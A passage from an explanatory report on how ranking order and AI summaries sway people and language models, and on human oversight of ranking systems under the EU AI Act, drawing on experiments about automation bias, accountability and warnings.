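where v is +1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one, and f is 1 if the summary came before the reviews and 0 if it came after. This gives the following shifts, in points on the five-point scale.

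| | Positive summary | Negative summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary before reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
| Summary after reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

A negative summary that came first had by far the most influence. The product descriptions may explain some of the difference between the effects of positive and negative summaries. If the descriptions had already given people a good opinion of the product, that opinion had more room to fall than to rise. The negative summaries were also harsher than Amazon's usually are, because the researchers made them by reversing the wording of real positive ones.

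Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whatever they see first. Their results support this for the summaries but not for the reviews, which had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. People therefore relied on the summary only conditionally, and could correct a first impression once they had read the evidence.

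However, the experiment made everyone read the evidence. On a real search page, a misleading summary most affects people who read nothing else, and Pew's results suggest that many people stop at the summary. Putting the summary below the evidence might help, but it would also make the summary much less convenient.

Participants did not always notice the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful although the summary had moved their rating more. The reverse happened in about 5%. These results were exploratory, and people can find a source helpful even if it doesn't change their minds.

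### Does order influence the models too?

When a language model chooses a hotel for a traveller, the order in which it receives the options may affect its choice. Position bias can then affect her even though she never saw the list. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) measured this effect in twelve models, ranging from small ones that run on a local computer to commercial ones such as Claude Opus 4.8. In the main test, each model made 3,024 choices among five invented hotels. The researchers randomised each hotel's place in the list, along with its guest rating, price and other features.

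Guest rating and price mattered most. A rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 raised a hotel's chance of being the recommended one by 31.6 percentage points, and a price of $249 instead of $129 lowered it by 30.0 points. Appearing in a later place instead of first lowered it by 2.1 to 3.7 points, or 2.9 on average.

The paper converts the 2.93-point advantage of first place into money. Raising a hotel's price by $120 a night lowers its recommendation rate by 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar. A hotel in first place could therefore charge about $11.70 more a night (2.93 ÷ 0.25) and be recommended as often as it would be further down at its original price.

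But the average hides a large difference between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. If the other eleven counted equally in the average, their own advantage for first place was only about

(12 × 2.93 − 26) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.8 points.

With no position bias, each of five hotels would get 20% of the recommendations. A position advantage of 0.8 percentage points barely changes that, but an advantage of 26 points gives the first hotel about 41% and each of the others about 15%. How much the order affects the recommendation a traveller gets therefore depends on which model she is using, and a search product may not show this.

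Most of these models seem less sensitive to order than people are. In the Covid-19 search experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, the odds of a click were about half as high in fifth place as in first. In the hotel test, the odds fell by only about a fifth between the same positions, even with Gemini 2.0 Flash included. The tasks were very different, and a person can stop reading after the second result, while a model processes all five hotels. But if order is the only concern, letting a model choose could reduce position bias. A small bias in a widely used model may still matter to the hotels, because it pushes every traveller's recommendation the same way, whereas people stop reading at different points.

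The test covered only the final choice among five hotels, so it can't show whether a good hotel would have reached the list.

Order can also affect the earlier step in which a model ranks a longer list of candidates. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, studied models that recommend films, books and clothes from sets of 25 items. In the film test, they moved one irrelevant item through every place in the input, changing nothing else. Its average rank in the output varied by about three places, and it ranked highest when it came fairly early in the input but not first.

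They also shuffled whole sets and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.845. A set of 25 has 300 pairs of items, so a tau of 0.845 means that two rankings order (1 − 0.845) ÷ 2 = 7.75% of the pairs differently, or about 23 pairs. Most of these swaps would make no difference to a user, but a swap across the cut-off determines whether an item appears at all.

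Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to order. But Zhang and colleagues tested only models they had trained for this task, with up to 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

Order sensitivity also seems fixable. A model designed to ignore the order of its input cut the variation from about three places to 0.06, but it ranked films somewhat less accurately. Another design cut it to 0.7 places and ranked films more accurately than the original model, though it differed from the original in several ways. The provider chooses the design, and a user who sees only the answer can't shuffle the candidates to check whether the recommendation stays the same.

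### What developers say an assistant should do

AI companies have published rules that address some of these problems. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under its 2025 editions, the assistant should express uncertainty when this would or should affect what the user does, and be more cautious when a mistake could be serious. On disputed questions, it should attribute views to the people who hold them and give more attention to the better-supported ones. It should not steer the user towards an agenda of its own.

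The Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question. From best to worst, they are a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How often an assistant should hedge depends on how far apart these are. Suppose they score 4, 3, 0, −3 and −6. Hedging then loses one point if the answer is right and saves three if it is wrong, so for an answer with probability p of being right, hedging is better when

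3 × (1 − p) > 1 × p,

which means when p is below 75%. Below 50%, giving no answer is better still. All of this assumes that the user notices the hedge. For someone who ignores it, a hedged wrong answer does as much damage as a confident one.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has and to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. It also asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. One reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging each of them slightly could make their opinions more alike.

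Under Anthropic's constitution, people can sensibly trust a good encyclopedia or doctor they can't check, provided that the source is reliable and their trust is sensitive to its reliability. This standard is reasonable, but meeting it depends on users as well as on Claude. The reference experiment and the work of Yazan and colleagues suggest that people's trust is often not very sensitive to whether an answer is right.

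Rules about how an assistant words its answers also can't fix errors made in earlier steps. An assistant could accurately describe its uncertainty about ten retrieved passages and still recommend the wrong hotel because the system never retrieved the page with the right one.

There is little direct evidence on how well AI search products follow these rules. Aral and colleagues cite a test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked ChatGPT Search, soon after its release, to identify the sources of 200 quotations. It was confidently wrong in 146 cases, the outcome that OpenAI ranks last. Current models may do much better. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models with web search had answered badly, but found that newer models could answer most of them.

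The hotel audit provides more recent evidence on whether an assistant's explanations help users judge its advice. Baig and colleagues had each model give a reason for its choice, then compared how often each feature appeared in the reasons with how much it affected the choices. The two broadly agreed, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But list position appeared in no more than 0.7% of any model's reasons, while the hotel's brand appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons although it had almost no effect overall. Leaving out list position isn't necessarily dishonest, because a model may have no way of detecting that the order influenced it. A traveller who reads that a hotel has excellent reviews and a fair price can confirm both without learning that it was also first on the list.

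## How is human oversight supposed to work when the user decides?

The person who oversees a ranked list is usually the person using it. A recruiter who picks applicants from the software's top ten is also the one who should notice when the top ten is wrong. In some other systems, the overseer only watches, as when a controller monitors a fleet of driverless cars.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats using and overseeing as two roles that one person can fill. A radiologist uses an AI tool when she reads a scan with its help, and oversees it when she overrides its diagnosis or reports a pattern of errors. Combining the roles is cheap, and the user often knows the case best. But the person checking the system is then also trying to finish the task, and has usually already seen the system's answer.

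### What an effective overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone whose stop button doesn't work. For an AI tool that assesses university applications, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard the tool's output and report problems to the provider. With only those powers, a recruiter can decline to invite a top-ten applicant she thinks is unsuitable. But even if she disregards the whole top ten, she can't invite anyone below the cut-off unless she can open the other applications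 and has permission to choose from them.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. The recruiter can learn this about the ten applicants on her list by reading their applications. She may know that the software has probably passed over someone good among the rest, but she doesn't know who it is.

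People who are looking for problems can miss even errors that appear on the list. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops in which 21 people examined the results of a Wikipedia search engine. In the last task, the researchers planted an irrelevant biography among the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. It normally ranked 17th, but they raised it by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and snippet. Participants at first accepted the list and questioned the biography only after the organisers prompted them several times to look more closely. The researchers attribute this to trust that the system had earned in earlier tasks. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to rule out that people were tired or thought one odd result didn't matter.

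The participants also wanted to know which documents the engine searched and how it ranked them. One compared filtering the results to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Rezk and colleagues cite supporting research by Jaenich and others, which found that whether people see an item depends more on its becoming a candidate at all than on its rank among the candidates.

Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues mention threats to it such as lack of sleep and work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Checking passport applications all day for a rare fraud may well be that dull, though reading ten job applications probably isn't. Time pressure mostly threatens the other conditions. A recruiter with half an hour may be fully alert and still unable to learn what is in 200 applications.

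Finally, an overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could have all the power, knowledge and self-control he needs, and use them to override every high ranking of a person of colour. A more ordinary problem is conflicting duties, as with the manager Sterz and colleagues describe, who must prevent unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look less suitable, she can't fully do both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests making the overseer's work more motivating, which could help with boredom but would not remove this conflict.

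Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer meets these conditions and also has fitting intentions. By this standard, a recruiter who receives only ten names is not responsible for the omission of other candidates and cannot effectively oversee it, however well she judges the ten.

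The definition is weak because it describes the overseer and not the results. The fingerprint examiners described earlier were qualified and could accept or reject every candidate, yet they missed more than a quarter of the matches. If every failure to recognise a match counts as a lack of sufficient knowledge, nobody can tell whether an overseer meets the condition until the errors come to light. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a better test because giving someone the right job description isn't enough to meet it. Markus Langer and Kevin Baum worked on both papers, so the newer test may develop the earlier view more than it disagrees with it.

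### What a perfect reviewer misses

In the invented example of 200 applicants, 20 are suitable and the recruiter reads the top ten. Suppose the software does well this time, and seven of the ten are suitable. A perfect reviewer keeps those seven and removes the other three, but she recovers none of the 13 suitable people below the cut-off.

Even a perfect ranking would leave out ten suitable people, only three fewer than the 13 left out here. Most of the omissions therefore come from the cut-off, which the deployer or the recruiter can change, rather than from the scores.

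To find out whether she is missing anyone, the recruiter could draw 30 of the other 190 applications at random and read those too. The chance that all 13 suitable people fall outside the sample is

(160/190) × (159/189) × … × (148/178) ≈ 0.10.

The chance that the sample of 30 misses all 13 suitable applicants is the product of 13 fractions, one for each applicant. The first is 160/190, because 160 of the 190 places are outside the sample. The second is 159/189, and so on. The product is about 10%, so the sample has about a 90% chance of containing at least one suitable applicant. At three minutes per application, reading the sample takes an hour and a half, compared with nine and a half hours for all 190.

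One suitable applicant in the sample is enough to show that the cut-off excludes suitable people. But on average the sample contains only about 2 of the 13 suitable applicants below the cut-off (30 × 13/190), so about 11 remain unread. If she finds two, her best estimate is about 13 among the 190, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 39. If she finds none, she can't conclude much, since that happens one time in ten even when there are 13.

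She might find a larger number of suitable applicants by reading the next 30 on the list, since a good ranking should put more of them there than near the bottom. But she wouldn't find out about applicants the software had badly misjudged and ranked 150th. A random sample could include them, so it is a better way to check the software, though a less efficient way to fill the job.

Checks of this kind work better across many decisions. If the deployer sampled 30 rejected applications for each of 20 similar vacancies and found suitable people at the same rate, the 600 applications would narrow the estimate to roughly 9 to 17 suitable people per vacancy. With enough data, the deployer could also see whether the suitable people below the cut-off were disproportionately women or older applicants, which a single sample with two suitable people is too small to show.

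An employer with one job to fill may not want to know whom the ranking left out. Seven suitable applicants are plenty, and the omissions harm 13 other people, who will never learn why they heard nothing. Overseeing omissions therefore takes more than a careful recruiter, because someone must also have the time, the access and a reason to look for them.

### Sharing the work of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers check individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic overseers look at the system's performance over many cases and can redesign or retrain it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties.

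In their hiring example, software scores recorded video interviews from 0 to 100%, based on what it learned from 1,000 earlier applicants. It first transcribes each interview, and makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, especially if the applicant's first language isn't English. These mistakes can lower the score. A tool warns the hiring manager about poor audio and transcription errors, and she can ignore the score and judge the applicant herself. A technician monitors whether the gap between different groups' scores grows. A compliance officer decides whether the problems they report amount to unfairness.

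In this case, a faulty transcript would tend to push a good applicant below the cut-off, where the hiring manager may not look. The warning tool would help only if it alerted her to every doubtful transcript, whatever the applicant's rank. The technician's figures avoid this problem if they include every applicant.

The example illustrates a framework and is not evidence that the arrangement works. Gaube and colleagues expect that errors may go unnoticed when there are many applicants and little time. Writing down the roles also showed that responsibility could become unclear between two designated overseers, since each might rely on the other to act.

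### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly about the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the system must enable overseers to do five things, as far as "appropriate and proportionate". The table's last column applies each one to the recruiter.

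| Clause of Article 14(4) | What overseers must be able to do | With a ranked list of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter needs to know how often it ranks suitable people below the cut-off |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | She may read the ten applications more carefully, but still can't see the other 190 |
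| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She needs to know what the score measures and how close the scores are |
| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can easily reject someone on the list, but can add someone only if she has access to the rest |
| (e) | Intervene in the system or stop it | Stopping it leaves her with 200 applications to read |

Sterz and colleagues find causal power and self-control in clauses (d) and (e), and epistemic access in (a) and (c). Little in the list corresponds directly to fitting intentions, although the threat of large fines gives companies a reason to comply. Sterz and colleagues also criticise the list for mentioning the system's output but not its input. This matters for rankings because a recruiter or examiner can't judge what a search missed without knowing what it searched.

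Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which can include searching a database for a face from surveillance footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Most of the candidate lists discussed earlier are read in those settings.

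Requiring a second person to confirm a match reduces false identifications but also means that more true matches are rejected. In the Maryland face experiment, volunteers who saw the label "same person" accepted 25% of strangers and 72% of true matches. If two such people judged independently and both had to agree, they would accept about 6% of strangers (0.25 × 0.25) but only 52% of true matches (0.72 × 0.72). The reduction in false identifications would probably be smaller in practice, because the same lookalike and label would mislead both people. Neither could identify a culprit whom the search had not returned.

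The deployer's main oversight duty, in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority should include permission to invite a candidate who is not on the list. The clause doesn't mention time, but a recruiter with half an hour for 200 applications probably lacks the necessary support.

### Which rankings are high-risk, and from when?

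Annex III of the Act lists uses that are generally high-risk, including recruitment, and parts of education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal justice. The Commission has estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Ordinary web search is not on the list as such. Rezk and colleagues note that a separate law, the Digital Services Act, treats search and ranking systems as a possible source of systemic risk to public discourse.

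The oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 incorporates the Omnibus.

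On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The guidelines are not strictly binding and do not cover how to carry out oversight. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guide to Article 14.

Under the draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid high-risk status by having a person make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is a duty that follows from the high-risk classification.

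Article 6(3) still exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk classification if they pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task. Human involvement can affect whether a system qualifies, according to Hogan Lovells, and the provider makes and documents that assessment itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a provider might conclude its system merely supports a human decision even though, because of automation bias, the system largely determines it. Article 14, including its clause on automation bias, would then not apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.

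This gap is probably small for hiring software. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal data looks like a clear case of profiling. The worry seems more serious for software that ranks documents, such as a tool that selects past judgments for a court to read.

### Awareness of a bias in someone else's workplace

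Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. The European Parliament had earlier referred to experiments on people's excessive confidence in AI, but the final Act barely explains why this bias matters more than others, such as algorithm aversion.

Their main objection is that the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the companies that should bear it. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias arises within the deployer's organization. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training, the working environment and whether people have to account for their decisions, all of which can affect the bias. For example, a provider could put a warning above every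 list of applicants but couldn't give the recruiter more time to read the applications.

Laux and Ruschemeier trace the mismatch to European product safety law, which focuses on manufacturers. They propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. Because Article 14 names automation bias, they argue, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26(2) should include measures against it, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This reading is plausible, but Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, and a deployer could argue that lawmakers would have put the duty there if they had wanted it.

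They also doubt that awareness is enough, and fear that providers will treat the clause as a duty to display a notice. The flight-task experiment gives some support to their concern, because the students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it didn't solve the problem.

Stronger measures could go too far. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider who wants to comply has a reason to make overseers more suspicious of the system, even when it is right. If overseers then rejected good recommendations, the deployer and the people affected would be worse off. Perhaps lawmakers accepted this because they preferred human mistakes to machines taking over decisions, but nothing in the Act confirms it.

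### Can anyone enforce it?

Awareness is a state of mind, so it is hard for a regulator to show that it was missing. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the argument that the provider only has to offer the means of awareness, whether or not overseers become aware, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, evidence that automation bias occurred could help to show that a company had failed in its duty.

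A single bad decision will rarely prove automation bias. If the recruiter invites an unsuitable applicant whom the software ranked second, she may have deferred to the ranking or misjudged him herself. Psychologists usually need many decisions under controlled conditions to tell the difference, and recreating a workplace as an experiment after the event would be slow and expensive. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records. A log of the recruiter approving ten names in 40 seconds, for example, would be good evidence of inattention.

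The right decision can also be unclear, even in hindsight. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and others in which a provider promises that its software will select people from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's and the selection falls short of the promised 80%.

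The deployer might still reasonably decide that it was fair. Even the closest possible split of seven interviews, four to three, fails the test for one sex or the other. EU discrimination law has also relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The provider, the deployer and a court could therefore disagree about whether the overseer had anything to correct.

Since lawmakers are unlikely to rewrite the Act soon, Laux and Ruschemeier suggest using the technical standards that will fill in its details. These should refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover other biases, and hold deployers responsible along with providers. This would keep the rules up to date, but proof would still be a problem because the research is unsettled enough that each side in a dispute could probably find an expert to support its case.

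### Does oversight make bad systems respectable?

Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green argues that there is little evidence that people can reliably oversee AI, and that requiring them to do so may legitimise flawed systems. A government might hesitate to let a biased algorithm make decisions alone, but feel able to use it if an official reviews every decision. If the official can't catch the bias, the review makes the system appear safer but changes little else. Gaube and colleagues cite Green for the same concern, that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

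It is also ironic for an organisation to ask people to supervise a system it bought because it expected the system to outperform them. In the face-matching experiments, participants with an accurate computer aid overruled many of its correct answers and still missed some of its mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed and that critics should not dismiss oversight before anyone has worked out when it is effective. They cite studies in which people did catch a system's errors, and a design that limits the person's task. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the system uses it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose any answer.

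This is in effect a ranked list whose cut-off leaves out the right answer at a rate known in advance. The recruiter doesn't know that rate for their own list. It suits tasks with one right answer, such as identifying an object in a picture. It would be harder to apply to hiring, where people disagree about who is suitable, or to a police search when the culprit may not be in the database.

The AI Act also addresses part of Green's objection. Oversight is only one of its requirements for high-risk systems, along with accuracy, data and risk management. Article 14(2) aims oversight particularly at the risks that remain after the other requirements are applied. The Commission's draft guidelines prevent providers from using a human reviewer to escape the rules altogether, apart from the limited exemption in Article 6(3).

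But a system can meet all the formal requirements and still have biases that its reviewers don't correct. The hiring experiments suggest that this is a real danger when the biases are moderate and the applicants are closely matched. Institutions should keep the reviewer, because removing them would leave the same system with even less of a check, but they should not count the reviewer as a safeguard until someone has shown that the review works. Green, as Sterz and colleagues report, similarly proposes that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it.

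### Testing whether oversight works

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to test whether human oversight meets legal requirements. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that the overseer knows about over-reliance, has had adequate training and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but a recruiter with half an hour to review ten names could pass on all three points and still rely too heavily on the ranking.

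The alternative is to observe overseers at work for a set period and measure how often they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the system correctly. The same method can be used to compare interfaces or working arrangements. It requires people who can run such studies, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the test when the software or the staff change.

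Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify its choice afterwards. Small businesses would struggle most with the uncertainty and might avoid using AI at all.

To test how well people oversee a ranking system, testers would need to plant errors on both sides of the cut-off. If they only planted unsuitable people in the top ten, the perfect reviewer would get full marks while 13 suitable applicants went unread. The testers would also need to include good rankings, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything.

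Such a test needs a lot of cases. If a recruiter catches 18 out of 20 planted errors, her success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. She may also be more alert than usual if she knows about the test or sees errors unusually often. The fingerprint researchers avoided alerting examiners to the test by sending them their lists as ordinary casework. A deployer could similarly add a few strong invented applications that the software is likely to rank low, and record whether anyone opens them.

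## What makes people check a ranking more carefully?

A deployer whose reviewers approve bad rankings can warn them, train them or change the software. It can also make them accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their decisions. In the flight-task experiment, students who felt that the computer aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, so making reviewers accountable might reduce errors.

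### Accountability

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in another flight simulation, published in 2000. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that people checked the aid more and made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

Experiments with other people and tasks have had less consistent results. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on airline pilots' performance, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) describe the same pattern among students and pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this pattern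 doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking. Pilots also already answer for their flights at work, so an experimenter's instruction may add little.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a more encouraging result from 52 students who identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose computer aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80%. This difference disappeared among students who were held accountable, which suggests that they made up for the worse aid by looking more carefully themselves.

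Whether accountability helps may depend on what people have to account for. Kupfer and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they made a decision, but not when they were responsible for how it turned out. A recruiter would then check more carefully if she had to explain how she compared the applicants than if she only had to answer for bad hires. But this doesn't fit well with the 2000 experiment, where accountability for accuracy, which looks like an outcome, did help. Wilkins also notes in a thesis on accountability that much of the research is about people dealing with other people, not machines.

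### Telling recruiters that they are responsible

*Check the box!*, by Kupfer and colleagues, tested how accountability affects people's use of a ranked list. In the experiment, 93 people, mostly students, chose five of ten applicants for each of two posts. Malin and colleagues evidently used the same experiment later to study attention, so the two papers are not independent evidence, but *Check the box!* also compares three sets of printed instructions.

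One group read only how to use the dashboard. A second group also read how the AI had assessed the applicants, that similar systems make errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. The third group instead read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the AI's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. (The researchers never asked those questions.)

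| Instructions | People | Detailed pages opened, first task | Correct choices out of 5, first task | Correct choices out of 5, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | 28 | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 |
| Possible errors | 33 | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Responsibility | 32 | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 |

People who had read about possible errors opened almost twice as many detailed pages in the first task as people given only general information. In the second task, they spent longer on the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. They did not choose significantly better applicants in either task. The responsibility instructions had no significant effect on checking or choices, although people who read them were more likely to say they had checked the AI because they felt responsible.

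Every group averaged more than four correct choices out of five, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Kupfer and colleagues also point out that responsibility is hard to vary in a laboratory, because participants expect to be evaluated regardless of the instructions.

Across all three groups, people who opened more pages chose better applicants, with correlations of up to 0.49. Yet the instructions that made people open more pages did not make them choose better. Careful people may both open more pages and choose better, in which case getting less careful people to open more pages would achieve little. The extra checking may also have been of the wrong things, such as the chatbot conversations, which were not needed to find the planted errors.

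People who had read about errors also rated their own decisions higher than those given general information (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). Two of the four questions behind the rating asked whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the AI's assessments unchecked, so the first group may have scored higher because they knew they had checked more, rather than because they were falsely confident.

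The experiment also varied how much the dashboard condensed its assessment. Half of the participants saw one percentage score for each applicant, and the rest saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score left the opening page sooner (after 106 seconds on average in the first task, against 181), perhaps because one number takes less time to read than three ratings. But they looked at the applicants' details just as much and chose just as well. These results don't support the abstract's recommendation to use less condensed data to reduce automation bias and improve decisions.

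### When is a check worth the time?

The students in this experiment had little to lose from a bad hire. A recruiter has more to lose, but she also has other work to do. In a simple model, a user who weighs the two checks an item only if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the system is wrong about the item, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is what the error would cost the user, and c is what the check costs her. All the figures that follow are invented for illustration.

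Suppose there is a 2% chance that a listed applicant is unsuitable, a check finds the problem half of the time, and an unsuitable applicant wastes 300 minutes of the recruiter's time. The expected saving from a check is

0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 minutes.

If the check takes five minutes, she won't do it. Suppose the employer then makes her account for every bad invitation, which takes another 300 minutes. Her loss doubles to 600 minutes and the expected saving from checking rises to six, so she checks. If the software provider later halves the error rate to 1%, the expected saving falls back to three minutes and she stops checking.

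Accountability strong enough to make people check mediocre software may therefore be too weak to make them check good software. Checking becomes worthwhile when the loss from a missed error reaches c ÷ (p × d), which is 500 minutes at an error rate of 2% and 1,000 minutes at 1%. At 0.1% it is 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks, and few employers would impose that large a loss on a recruiter for one bad invitation. It may be reasonable for her not to check every item from such a system. But the formula counts only her own loss. If it included the harm to applicants, many more checks would be worthwhile.

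The recruiter loses almost nothing when a suitable applicant is ranked below the cut-off, because nobody complains to her about a person she never saw. So p × d × L is close to zero however bad the ranking is, while checking the applicants below the cut-off can take hours. Holding her accountable only for the people she invites doesn't change this.

Accountability can even discourage checking. If the recruiter has to explain her decisions only when she departs from the ranking, following it becomes the safe choice. An employer could avoid this by asking her to explain a random selection of her decisions, whether or not she followed the ranking.

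Of the other measures, a warning raises the user's estimate of p, and a clear display of the evidence can raise d or lower c. If the recruiter could check an applicant in two minutes instead of five, she would do so even at the original saving of three minutes. But the model assumes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and that errors remain because checking takes too much effort. People also miss errors in plain view, when a check would take almost no effort.

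### Warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to play doctors and decide whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the answer depended only on which colour was more common. Everyone had to pass a practice test first.

For the first 60 samples, a label above the picture showed an AI's recommendation. The recommendation was wrong for ten samples, which all had the same 60/40 split between the colours, and right for the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows the percentage of mistakes on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

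| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Mistakes with the AI | Mistakes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
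| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI to help them | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, a two-sentence message on the screen nearly halved the mistakes. In the third, a preregistered repeat, the same message made almost no difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute acknowledge this and suggest that more extensive or more noticeable measures may be needed.

They also conclude from the first experiment that it is better to tell people how often an AI is wrong than how often it is right. The group told about the 20% error rate did better on average than the group told how often the AI was right, but the difference was not significant. Only the group told the error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

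The same problem affects the claim that, in the third experiment, the warning kept people from copying the AI's bias after the AI was switched off. The warned group's mistakes fell to 15%, which was not significantly different from the 6% among people who never had the AI. The unwarned group's 24% was significantly different from that 6%, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

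As the table shows, people who had only the picture got 4% of these samples wrong, while people who also had a wrong label got about a third of them wrong. The picture was directly below the label, so checking took only a glance. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had the AI's help said they had noticed it make mistakes. In the first, the uninformed group estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when the true rate was 17%), yet followed its wrong advice most often. Like the people with computer help in the face-matching experiments, they knew roughly how often the system failed but were much worse at recognizing when it did.

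### Training

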